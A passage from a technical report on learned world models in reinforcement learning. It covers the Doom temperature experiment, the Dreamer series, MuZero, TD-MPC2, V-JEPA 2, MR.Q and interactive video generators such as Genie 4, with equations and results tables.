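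A second experiment, based on the game Doom, trained the controller on imagined experience. The player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task. Here the predictor also learned to predict whether the player would die, so it could replace the game entirely, and the controller trained without seeing a real frame.

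At first the controller learned to exploit flaws in the predictor, moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. None of this worked in the real game. To fix the problem, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the predictor's "temperature", which controls how random its outcomes are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

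| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the model produced only its most likely outcomes and the monsters never fired, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. More randomness made the controller's tricks unreliable, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from. The best controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, even though the model couldn't accurately track the number of monsters. A model can therefore be wrong in many ways and still be useful for training. But scores in the model didn't show which temperature was best, so finding it required tests in the real game.

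### Dreamer's world model

Random play was enough to train these models because both games are simple. Harder games require the usual loop of acting and retraining the model. The Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, uses this loop. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the third version, DreamerV3, in a 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and a 2025 Nature paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

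Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design from an earlier system called PlaNet. Its latent state has two parts. The deterministic part, h, is a memory that the network calculates from the previous latent state and action. The random part, z, is a code that the network draws from a probability distribution:

- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- code, with the image xₜ available: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
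- code, predicted without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Other parts of the model use h and z to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image.

Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that random sampling lets the model produce several plausible futures. Suppose a camera shows the slippery corridor, and the agent tries to move right from position 3. The memory h holds the old position and the action. A good predictor p gives a probability of 0.8 to the code for position 4 and 0.2 to the code for position 3. When the next image arrives, the encoder q can use it to identify which position the agent is in. In a rollout there is no image, so the model draws a code from p and continues from there.

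Training minimizes a sum of three losses, L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep. The prediction loss makes the latent state informative:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ),

where r is the reward and c records whether the episode continues. The other two losses have the same value,

max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]),

but they change different networks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the encoder's. If the encoder is certain that the agent reached position 4, the divergence is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the agent slipped, it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The dynamics loss L_dyn adjusts only the predictor, to bring it closer to the encoder. The representation loss L_rep adjusts only the encoder, so that it produces codes that are easier to predict.

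Too strong a representation loss would favour the useless solution Zhu warns about, in which the code is always the same. Its weight is therefore only 0.1, and both losses stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1. That threshold would be too high for the corridor, which has much less to predict than an ordinary camera image. Learning there would stop as soon as the predictor gave each outcome a probability of about 0.37.

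### From an image to a better policy

Dreamer also has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a latent state. One training step works like this:

1. Dreamer draws 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps from its store of past experience.
2. The world model goes through each sequence. At every step it updates its memory, predicts the next code, encodes the actual image, and reconstructs the image and reward. Training then adjusts its weights to reduce the three losses.
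3. Starting from latent states in these recordings, the actor chooses an action and the model predicts the next latent state. They repeat this for 15 steps without producing any images.
4. The model predicts the reward at each imagined step, and the critic estimates what would follow.
5. These numbers give a target for each imagined state, which Dreamer uses to update the critic and the actor.

The target mixes imagined rewards with the critic's estimates. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, with c added to mark the end of an episode, it is

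Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ],

where v is the critic's estimate, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. At the end of the rollout, R is simply the critic's estimate.

Suppose the actor goes right twice from position 3 in imagination, and both moves succeed. Reaching position 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The critic's estimates are 5 for position 3 and 6 for position 4. The target for position 4 is 10, and the target for position 3 is 0.997 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 10), or 9.77. Training moves the critic's estimate for position 3 towards 9.77. This target is 4.77 higher than the estimate, so going right turned out better than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to go right from position 3.

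More exactly, training changes the actor to increase

Σ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) ] ln π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + ηH.

S is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of recent targets. Dividing by S lets the same settings work whether a game awards 10 points or 10,000. H measures how random the actor's choices are, and including it with a small weight, η = 0.0003, keeps the actor exploring.

Dreamer's short rollouts of fifteen steps limit compounding error. They also make it rely heavily on its critic to estimate later rewards, since a reward just beyond the rollout still has 96% of its weight after discounting.

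When Dreamer plays, it takes whatever action the actor proposes, a way of acting that LeCun calls Mode-1. The world model still runs, but only to compute the latent state that the actor takes as input.

### The same settings for more than 150 tasks

Experts usually have to adjust a reinforcement learning system's settings for each new type of task. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with fixed settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. They trained a new agent for each task, so only the learning method carried over between tasks, not any knowledge of the world.

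The main comparison was with PPO, a widely used model-free method, which also had fixed settings. DreamerV3 did better than PPO in all eight groups of tasks, and it matched or beat most of the specialized methods. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, it outscored two model-free agents that had ten times as much experience but were not designed for efficiency. EfficientZero scored higher than DreamerV3 on a test that allows only two hours of play per Atari game, but EfficientZero restarts levels early, which makes the scores hard to compare. DreamerV3 beat MuZero overall on the full set of Atari games, though MuZero's Beam Rider score in the 2023 preprint is more than five times DreamerV3's. MuZero also uses a learned model, for planning, so this comparison is between two kinds of world model.

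The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the value of a world model either. Both methods had the same amount of experience, but DreamerV3 reused its experience many times and needed about ten times as much computing time at its usual setting for Atari. The extra computing is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot, but not when a fast simulator can supply it.

To investigate where DreamerV3's performance comes from, Hafner and colleagues stopped one training signal at a time from shaping the latent state, testing the agent on 14 tasks. Blocking the signal from image reconstruction hurt performance much more than blocking the signals from rewards and values. DreamerV3 therefore learns mostly from predicting what it sees. This supports LeCun's argument that an agent learns more from observations than from rewards, although some agents do well without reconstructing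 images. The experiment doesn't show how much the imagined rollouts contribute, because a good latent state might also help an actor that practised only on real experience, as the predictor's memory helped in the car-racing game.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft takes place in a large, randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The sequence is very hard to discover by trial and error, and earlier agents that found diamonds had relied on recordings of human play or on a series of practice tasks that got harder as the agent improved.

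DreamerV3 learned from scratch. In each episode, it received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, plus tiny rewards for staying healthy. All ten DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the agents trained with three other methods, including PPO, found any.

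Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of its half-hour episodes. It also played a somewhat easier version of Minecraft than people do, in which blocks broke faster, a single action could craft an item, and the agent received its inventory as a list of numbers.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

An agent can safely learn by trial and error for 1,400 hours in a game, but not in a kitchen. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained their next agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded gameplay by paid players using an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

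Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent model with a transformer of 1.6 billion weights, which predicts compressed video frames. It produces each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in four passes, where similar models typically need 64 or more. This makes it fast enough to run at the speed of the game on one graphics processor. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded video, given the players' actions.
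2. The agent learns to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when each task is complete.
3. The agent practises the tasks in imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy it learned by imitation.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap took two precautions so that the model would predict the effects of an action rather than what usually happens. They didn't give the frame predictor the agent's current task, because it could then have learned that players who set out to mine iron usually get some, and predicted iron whatever the agent did. They also trained it on ordinary stretches of play rather than recordings selected for success, which would have made its predictions too optimistic.

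To test the model, a person played inside it, attempting 16 tasks such as building a wall and riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of them, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best of the earlier Minecraft models. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would add large structures that the player had never built. This was a wrong prediction of what the player's actions did, though it may have been a fair prediction of what usually comes next, since players who place a few blocks often go on to build something.

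The agents then played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. The table shows how often they obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | With imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
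| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a general model trained on text and images with far more data and computing power than the world model. Starting from the world model still worked better, so learning to predict the game's video produced knowledge that was useful for playing it. The last two columns compare the same agent before and after imagined practice, which makes them the clearest measure of its effect in any of these experiments. Practice made little difference to the easy items but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29%, and successful agents made one about four minutes sooner. The diamond result is weaker evidence because 0.7% is only seven episodes.

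All four agents in the table also followed a fixed list of 25 instructions written by people, starting with collecting logs and ending with mining diamonds. An agent built on the same world model and trained only to imitate players made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task instructions and 0.1% without them. The instructions therefore mattered more than imagined practice did. LeCun's design leaves open how an agent could divide a long task into subgoals itself.

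The comparison is also limited because every rival agent learned by imitation. None applied reinforcement learning to the recordings without a world model, so the experiment shows that imagined practice improves on imitation, but not that the improvement requires a world model.

### How many recordings need action labels

Most video on the internet doesn't include a record of the actions people took. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how much this matters by training the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but hiding most of the actions. They scored its predictions against real footage on a scale from 0% for a model trained without any actions to 100% for one trained with all of them.

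| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

So 4% of the labels gave most of the benefit. The model apparently learned how the game behaves from the video and needed the labels mainly to connect that knowledge to mouse and keyboard inputs. But the test covered predictions of only 16 frames, less than a second of play. The agent that found diamonds was trained with all the labels, and the paper doesn't report how well an agent would do with 100 hours of them.

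### Transfer beyond the training environment

Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new world, so these agents can cope with unfamiliar landscapes, but the rules, materials and controls stay the same. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested a larger change by removing all the actions from the training recordings of the Nether and the End, two regions that look quite unlike the rest of the game. In those regions, the model still scored 76% for pixel accuracy and 80% for structural similarity. It had applied what it learned about the controls elsewhere to regions where its training video came without key presses. An earlier model trained without any video of these regions made poor predictions in the Nether.

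The model also has weaknesses within the game. It can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, so an agent that practises in it can't learn much about remembering where it left something a minute earlier. Items in the inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4 provides less evidence about the physical world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the same kind of model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. But the researchers didn't train a robot policy in the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a later system, World-VLA-Loop, that uses imagined practice to improve robot policies. World-VLA-Loop keeps retraining its model on what the improved policy does, because a fixed model fails most often in the new states that a changed policy reaches. This brings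 back the loop of acting and learning that Dreamer 4 did without, along with some of the cost and risk of real trials.

Another successor, *DreamTest* (2026), uses a learned model to look for an agent's failures. It adapts Dreamer's recurrent state-space model to predict how a trained agent would behave from a proposed starting situation and whether it would fail. Testers can then search many situations without running the agent in each one.

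Hafner and Yan have since left Google DeepMind to found Embo, a company that builds world models for humanoid robots. Embo raised $110 million in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*). It plans to train its models on large amounts of internet video, so that robots can handle situations nobody prepared them for. For this to work, what the models learn from unlabelled video must carry over to a robot's own movements. The Dreamer 4 experiments tested this kind of transfer only between regions of a single game.

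## Models that predict only what decisions need

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 learn by predicting what the agent will see. On a real street, that would include every leaf moving in the wind and every advert on a passing bus. Most of this is unpredictable, and a car that could predict it would drive no better. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, argue that models trained to reconstruct images use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant.

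Average pixel error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and the ball in the game Breakout covers only a few of them. A model that draws the bricks perfectly but loses the ball has a tiny average error but is useless for playing. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty for the worst-predicted pixel so that the model couldn't achieve a low error by predicting only the easy parts well.

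The alternative is to leave out the images and train a model only on what a planner uses, which is mainly rewards and values.

### Value equivalence

When a planner evaluates an action, it averages the reward and the value of the next state:

E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where v gives each state a number, such as an estimate of the reward still to come. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and every function v in a chosen set.

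Equivalent models can predict very different moves. Suppose that moving in the slippery corridor gives no reward, γ is 1, and v gives positions 2, 3, 4 and 5 the values 4, 5, 6 and 10. From position 3, "right" succeeds with probability 0.8, so the true expected value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. A second model predicts a jump to position 5 with probability 0.3 and a step back to position 2 with probability 0.7. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4, which is also 5.8. Neither of the moves it predicts can happen, but a planner using this v would compute the same value for "right" with either model.

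A larger set of functions rules out more models. The corridor's transition function has 40 free probabilities, four for each of the ten combinations of position and action. A constant v rules out nothing, because probabilities always add up to 1. Each further independent function removes ten free probabilities, so five functions, including the constant, leave only the true model. Similarly, in the recovery theorems, success at one goal is compatible with many environments, and adding enough different goals narrows them to one.

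In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that a model predict the correct total reward for every deterministic policy. Many models may meet this requirement, and Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. For example, if a lamp flickers in the corridor without affecting the rewards, the model can predict anything about the lamp.

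Such a model approximates only the parts of the transition function that affect rewards, so it fits this report's definition of a world model only loosely.

### How MuZero learns and searches

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built at DeepMind, is the best-known system of this type. Its predecessor AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible moves with a simulator that followed the rules. MuZero has no simulator and learns three functions instead:

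- The representation function h turns recent observations into a code, s⁰.
- The dynamics function g takes a code and an action, and predicts the reward and the next code: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a code and outputs a policy p, which is a probability for each action, and a value v.

In training, MuZero encodes one moment from a recorded game and then applies g five times, using the actions that the player really took. It adjusts all three functions together to reduce

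Σₖ [ ℓ(reward: uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓ(value: zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓ(policy: πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ],

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The target u is the reward received. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next several steps plus a search's estimate of what follows. The target π is the share of a search's attempts that went to each action. Nothing in the sum compares a code with the board or the screen, so the codes can contain whatever makes these three predictions accurate.

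MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts from the current code and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one it hasn't tried. It then uses g and f to add the resulting code to the tree, and updates the average result of every action along the path. The score of an action is approximately

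Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's average result so far (0 if untried), P is its probability under the policy, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that code.

In a corridor without the slippery floor, the agent is at position 3 with two moves left. Position 1 is worth 0.4, and position 5 is worth 1. The policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The value function correctly rates position 2 at 0.4 but underrates position 4, which is one step from the larger reward, at 0.3. When scores tie, the search happens to choose the moves shown.

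| Simulation | Score of "left" | Score of "right" | Moves simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 0.3 (value) |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | left | 0.4 (value) |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | left, left | 0.4 (reward) |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | right, right | 1 (reward) |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.07 | right, right | 1 (reward) |

After two simulations, "left" looks better, and a planner that stopped there would choose it. By the fourth simulation, the search has tried "right" so much less often than "left" that the bonus for "right" outweighs its lower average, and looking one step further reveals the larger reward. Three of the five simulations began with "right", so the policy's new target for "right" is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Training on such targets gradually stores the search results in the policy.

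### MuZero's results and its model's errors

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, had a median of 1,921% after nearly twice as much experience. A version of MuZero that repeatedly reran its search on old games had a median of 731% after 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent with the same amount of data.

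Longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training, and it gained as much from them as AlphaZero did using the true rules. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the policy played well with almost no search.

The model is less accurate than these scores might suggest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and Breakout, then compared predicted rewards with real ones. The errors grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero rarely chose. They then replaced the policy's probabilities with equal ones, so that the search could explore freely, and estimated values from rollouts in the model. With these changes, the search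 failed completely on two of the three tasks.

MuZero's policy therefore limits model exploitation as well as saving time. It keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, which has much the same effect as a penalty for uncertainty. Losses like MuZero's also have a theoretical problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as researchers normally use them, these losses don't always recover the correct model and value function, and it proposes corrections. MuZero aims for value equivalence, but the model it learns only approximates it.

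### TD-MPC2

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a related agent for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a robot's joint, rather than a short list of actions like a game controller's. The agent predicts rewards, values and the next code without reconstructing observations, and it chooses actions by model predictive control. It considers short action sequences, some of which come from a learned policy, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value of the final state.

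TD-MPC2 used the same settings for 104 simulated control tasks and did better than both DreamerV3 and SAC, a standard model-free method, in all four groups of tasks. The agents in these tasks received measurements such as joint angles. On ten tasks with camera images instead, TD-MPC2 did only about as well as DreamerV3 and the model-free method DrQ-v2. Hansen and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to do 80 tasks each, and the average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million weights to 70.6 with 317 million.

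Agents can score well without accurate rollouts here too. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simple arm. They ran each model forward on recorded actions and compared the predicted codes with codes computed from what really happened. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards from camera images even when their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. These errors often arose because the models estimated speeds badly.

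The recorded actions were random, so the models may have been more accurate for the agents' usual behaviour. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also had TD-MPC2 plan using only its predicted codes, without its learned rewards, values and policy. Agents with accurate rollouts did as well as before, while those trained on images of the pendulum and the cart did much worse. The other components had apparently been compensating for an inaccurate model.

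### The cost of fitting a model to one set of rewards

A model that is correct only for certain values can fail when those values change. If position 2 in the corridor becomes worth 8 instead of 4, the true result for "right" from position 3 is still 5.8, but the model with the impossible moves now gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. An agent with the full transition table would not need to relearn anything.

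Anand and colleagues measured how well MuZero performed on new goals by training it on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and testing it on others. They compared it with a model-free Q-learning agent that was otherwise as similar as possible.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
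| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |

MuZero lost most of its ability on the new tasks, though it still did better than Q-learning. Its narrow model can't fully explain this, because reconstructing images didn't help until the agent had practised. The agents weren't told what the new tasks rewarded, so they also had to discover the goal. Anand and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause, along with training data that covered only what the old tasks required.

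Some knowledge carries over to new tasks. After training on 70 tasks, TD-MPC2 scored about twice as high on ten others as an agent trained from scratch, when both had 20,000 steps of practice on the new tasks.

### Predicting codes instead of images

A model can learn without predicting pixels or relying on rewards. In joint-embedding prediction, which LeCun proposed for the world model in his 2022 design, an encoder turns each observation into a code, and a predictor estimates the next observation's code from the current code and the action. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual codes. The predictor never has to reconstruct the image, so the encoder can leave out details such as leaves and adverts.

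It is also free to leave out everything else. Suppose the predictor is typically off by 0.2. If the encoder halves every number in its codes, the error halves to 0.1 and the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, although the predictions are no more informative. A constant code, the useless solution that Dreamer's training also has to avoid, brings the error to zero. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it:

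- **Stop-gradient.** Training adjusts the predicted code to match the actual one, but not the other way round. A constant code would still be a perfect solution, but training no longer pushes the actual codes towards the predictions.
- **Contrastive training.** The predicted code must be closer to the next observation's code than to the codes of other observations. With a constant code, the model could only guess.
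- **Regularization.** A penalty applies if the codes of different observations vary too little.
- **Other predictions.** The code must also be good enough to predict something else, such as the reward or the image.

TD-MPC2 combines a stop-gradient with predictions of reward and value, while Dreamer reconstructs the image. Neither method guarantees that the encoding keeps all the information that might be relevant to a future decision. An encoding could vary widely across images and still omit a small object that matters.

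In at least one direct comparison, predicting codes worked better than predicting pixels. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 simple video games and tested it on new levels. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.50. The score rose to 0.57 when MuZero also had to reconstruct images, and to 0.64 when it had to predict its own future codes instead.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

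In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta used joint-embedding prediction to control real robot arms. Their model, V-JEPA 2, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any data on actions, by predicting the codes of hidden parts of each clip. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, which also received the arm's movements, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

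The robot's goal is a photograph of the desired result. It uses model predictive control, searching for the sequence of movements whose predicted code is closest to the photograph's code. Changing the goal only requires a new photograph, so this design avoids MuZero's dependence on the rewards used in training.

In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot using V-JEPA 2 picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. With Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, the rates were 15% and 10%. Planning alone can't explain the gap, because the two systems differed in many other ways. People also gave V-JEPA 2 photographs of intermediate steps, such as the robot holding the cup, so it didn't have to divide the task into subgoals itself.

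LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is continuing this line of work. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports a talk that its co-founder Pascale Fung gave at a machine learning conference in July 2026. Fung argued that a model should get causes and effects right rather than every pixel, and that joint-embedding models are smaller, faster and less sensitive to noise than video generators. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, joint-embedding models did better than general-purpose generative models, which scored at most 55.6%, but worse than people, who were nearly perfect.

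LeWorldModel, which Fung lists among the results from LeCun's circle, is a small model that learns without rewards or image reconstruction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested it and found that its rollouts weren't accurate enough for a planner to earn high rewards. Unlike TD-MPC2, it had no learned policy or values to make up for the errors. The three tasks were deliberately simple, so such models may also struggle with harder ones.

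### Prediction without planning

Agents with learned models often do better than model-free agents, but planning may not be the reason, because learning to predict also changes the code that the policy works from. MR.Q, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two effects. It trains an encoder to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode ends, and gives the resulting code to its policy and value function. It never plans or learns from imagined experience.

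Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared MR.Q with Newt, a 2026 successor to TD-MPC2 that learns hundreds of tasks and plans with its model. Fujimoto co-wrote this paper too. With 10 million steps of experience each, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks. When each agent learned 200 tasks at once, MR.Q learned faster, but the two finished with similar scores. MR.Q also needed less computing time.

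These results show that an agent can do without planning on such tasks, but they are weaker evidence about the value of prediction. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested TD3, an older model-free method with no predictive training, and it matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tried it. Newt was therefore a fairly weak baseline at this amount of data, and its designers had evaluated it at 100 million steps. The comparison between MR.Q and TD3 is more informative. MR.Q did better in three of the four groups and about as well in the other, which suggests that learning to predict does help.

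Anand and colleagues had earlier separated the two effects within one system, using the same 16 games and the same amount of experience for each agent.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero, which also plans | 0.50 |

Training the model accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement, even though the second agent never planned with it. Planning, including its use to set better training targets, accounted for the rest. These shares depend on the task. In Go, where one wrong move can lose a game many moves later, MuZero played much better with longer searches.

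Planning should help most when an agent faces a goal it hasn't practised. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested MR.Q and Newt on 28 such tasks. Before any practice, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt 0.09, where 1 is full marks. Both agents mostly failed, so the test is weak evidence about planning in general. Newt's planner may also have been at a disadvantage, because it relies on reward predictions learned from the old tasks. To plan for a new goal, an agent needs a model that predicts what its actions will do and a way to recognize success, such as the photograph V-JEPA 2 uses.

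## Video generators tested as simulators of the physical world

Unlike V-JEPA 2, which plans with codes that people can't view as images, a video generator produces the whole picture, including details such as leaves and adverts. A robot policy that takes camera images as input can therefore act inside a generated video without any changes, so developers hope to train and test robots and cars in generated worlds. Whether this works depends on how accurately the video shows the effects of their actions, which is hard to judge by watching it.

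### Adding actions to a video generator

An ordinary video generator takes a text description, and often a first image, and produces a complete clip. To turn it into a world model, developers make it produce a few frames at a time and give it an action at each step. Training then requires video with a record of the actions taken, which most internet video lacks.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to infer the missing actions. The system, also called Genie, learned from 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the buttons the players pressed. One network takes the frames so far and the next frame, and assigns the change one of eight codes, called latent actions. A second network is trained to reproduce the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too little to describe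 a picture, so the code is most useful when it supplies what the earlier frames leave open. In these games, that is mostly what the player's character did.

A separate predictor learns to generate frames from the same codes. A player chooses a code at each step, so Genie no longer needs the network that inferred the codes. Players have to discover what each code does, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. But Bruce and colleagues found that a code had the same effect across different starting images, even sketches and photographs.

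A latent action describes what changed in the picture, which isn't always what the agent did. Videos of the slippery corridor would show the agent moving right, moving left or staying put, so three codes would be enough. The code for "moved right" would always take the agent from position 3 to position 4, although the real action works only 80% of the time. A planner that treated this code as an action would plan as if the floor weren't slippery. Connecting the codes to real controls also requires some recordings that include the agent's actions, though the Dreamer 4 experiments suggest that a small share of the recordings may be enough.

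### Interactive generators in late 2026

The first Genie produced small, blurry platform games. Late in 2024 the company Decart released Oasis, the Minecraft model later compared with Dreamer 4's. Willison (2024) noted that when the player looked straight up at the sky, Oasis could lose the surroundings and generate new ones. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes the output of Genie 3, released in 2025, as 720p video at 24 frames per second that stays consistent "for minutes".

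Two of the strongest systems at the end of 2026 are Google's Genie 4 and Runway's GWM Worlds 2. Google opened Genie 4 to some subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The table's details come from the vendors' own pages, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* and Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026).

| | Genie 4 | GWM Worlds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | no resolution given | 720p, 24 frames per second |
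| Length of a session | around a minute | no fixed limit |
| Movement and camera | keyboard and mouse | text actions, which users can assign to keys, and continuous camera motion |
| Other actions | text, such as a change in the weather | text addressed to a character or to the scene |
| Admitted weaknesses | objects shift or drift over time, and interactions between several agents are inaccurate | detail and geometry degrade in fast turns, and long-term memory is imperfect |

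Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, whereas Google DeepMind's page lists a limit of about one minute of continuous interaction. Runway's model has no fixed limit, but it drops older frames as it goes, so anything that appeared only in those frames can change. It always has access to the first frame and the opening description.

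Both systems accept almost any action a user can describe. That suits games and films, but it makes the systems harder to evaluate as predictors, because a description of an action often includes its result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have predicted the fall from physics or may only have followed a prompt that mentioned falling. The same doubt applies to Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration, in which a Gemini model plans a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption. If a caption says that the arm lifts a cup, the video will probably show the cup rising. A real robot acts by moving its joints, and whether the cup rises depends on its grip.

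Runway describes a slightly stricter test. A software agent controlled a humanoid robot in a generated world with a red flag and a blue flag, and could move it only forward, backward, left and right. The agent got the robot to each flag on the first attempt, and then to both in the requested order. The generated world must therefore have responded to the direction of movement, at least in this simple scene. Neither company's page compares the generated results with those of a physical robot.

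### Familiar and unfamiliar motion

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a generator can learn the laws of motion from video alone. The researchers trained generators from scratch on up to three million simple animations, made with a hand-written simulator, of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The generator saw the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produced the rest. The animations contained no actions, so the study tested whether the generator could continue a motion that had already begun.

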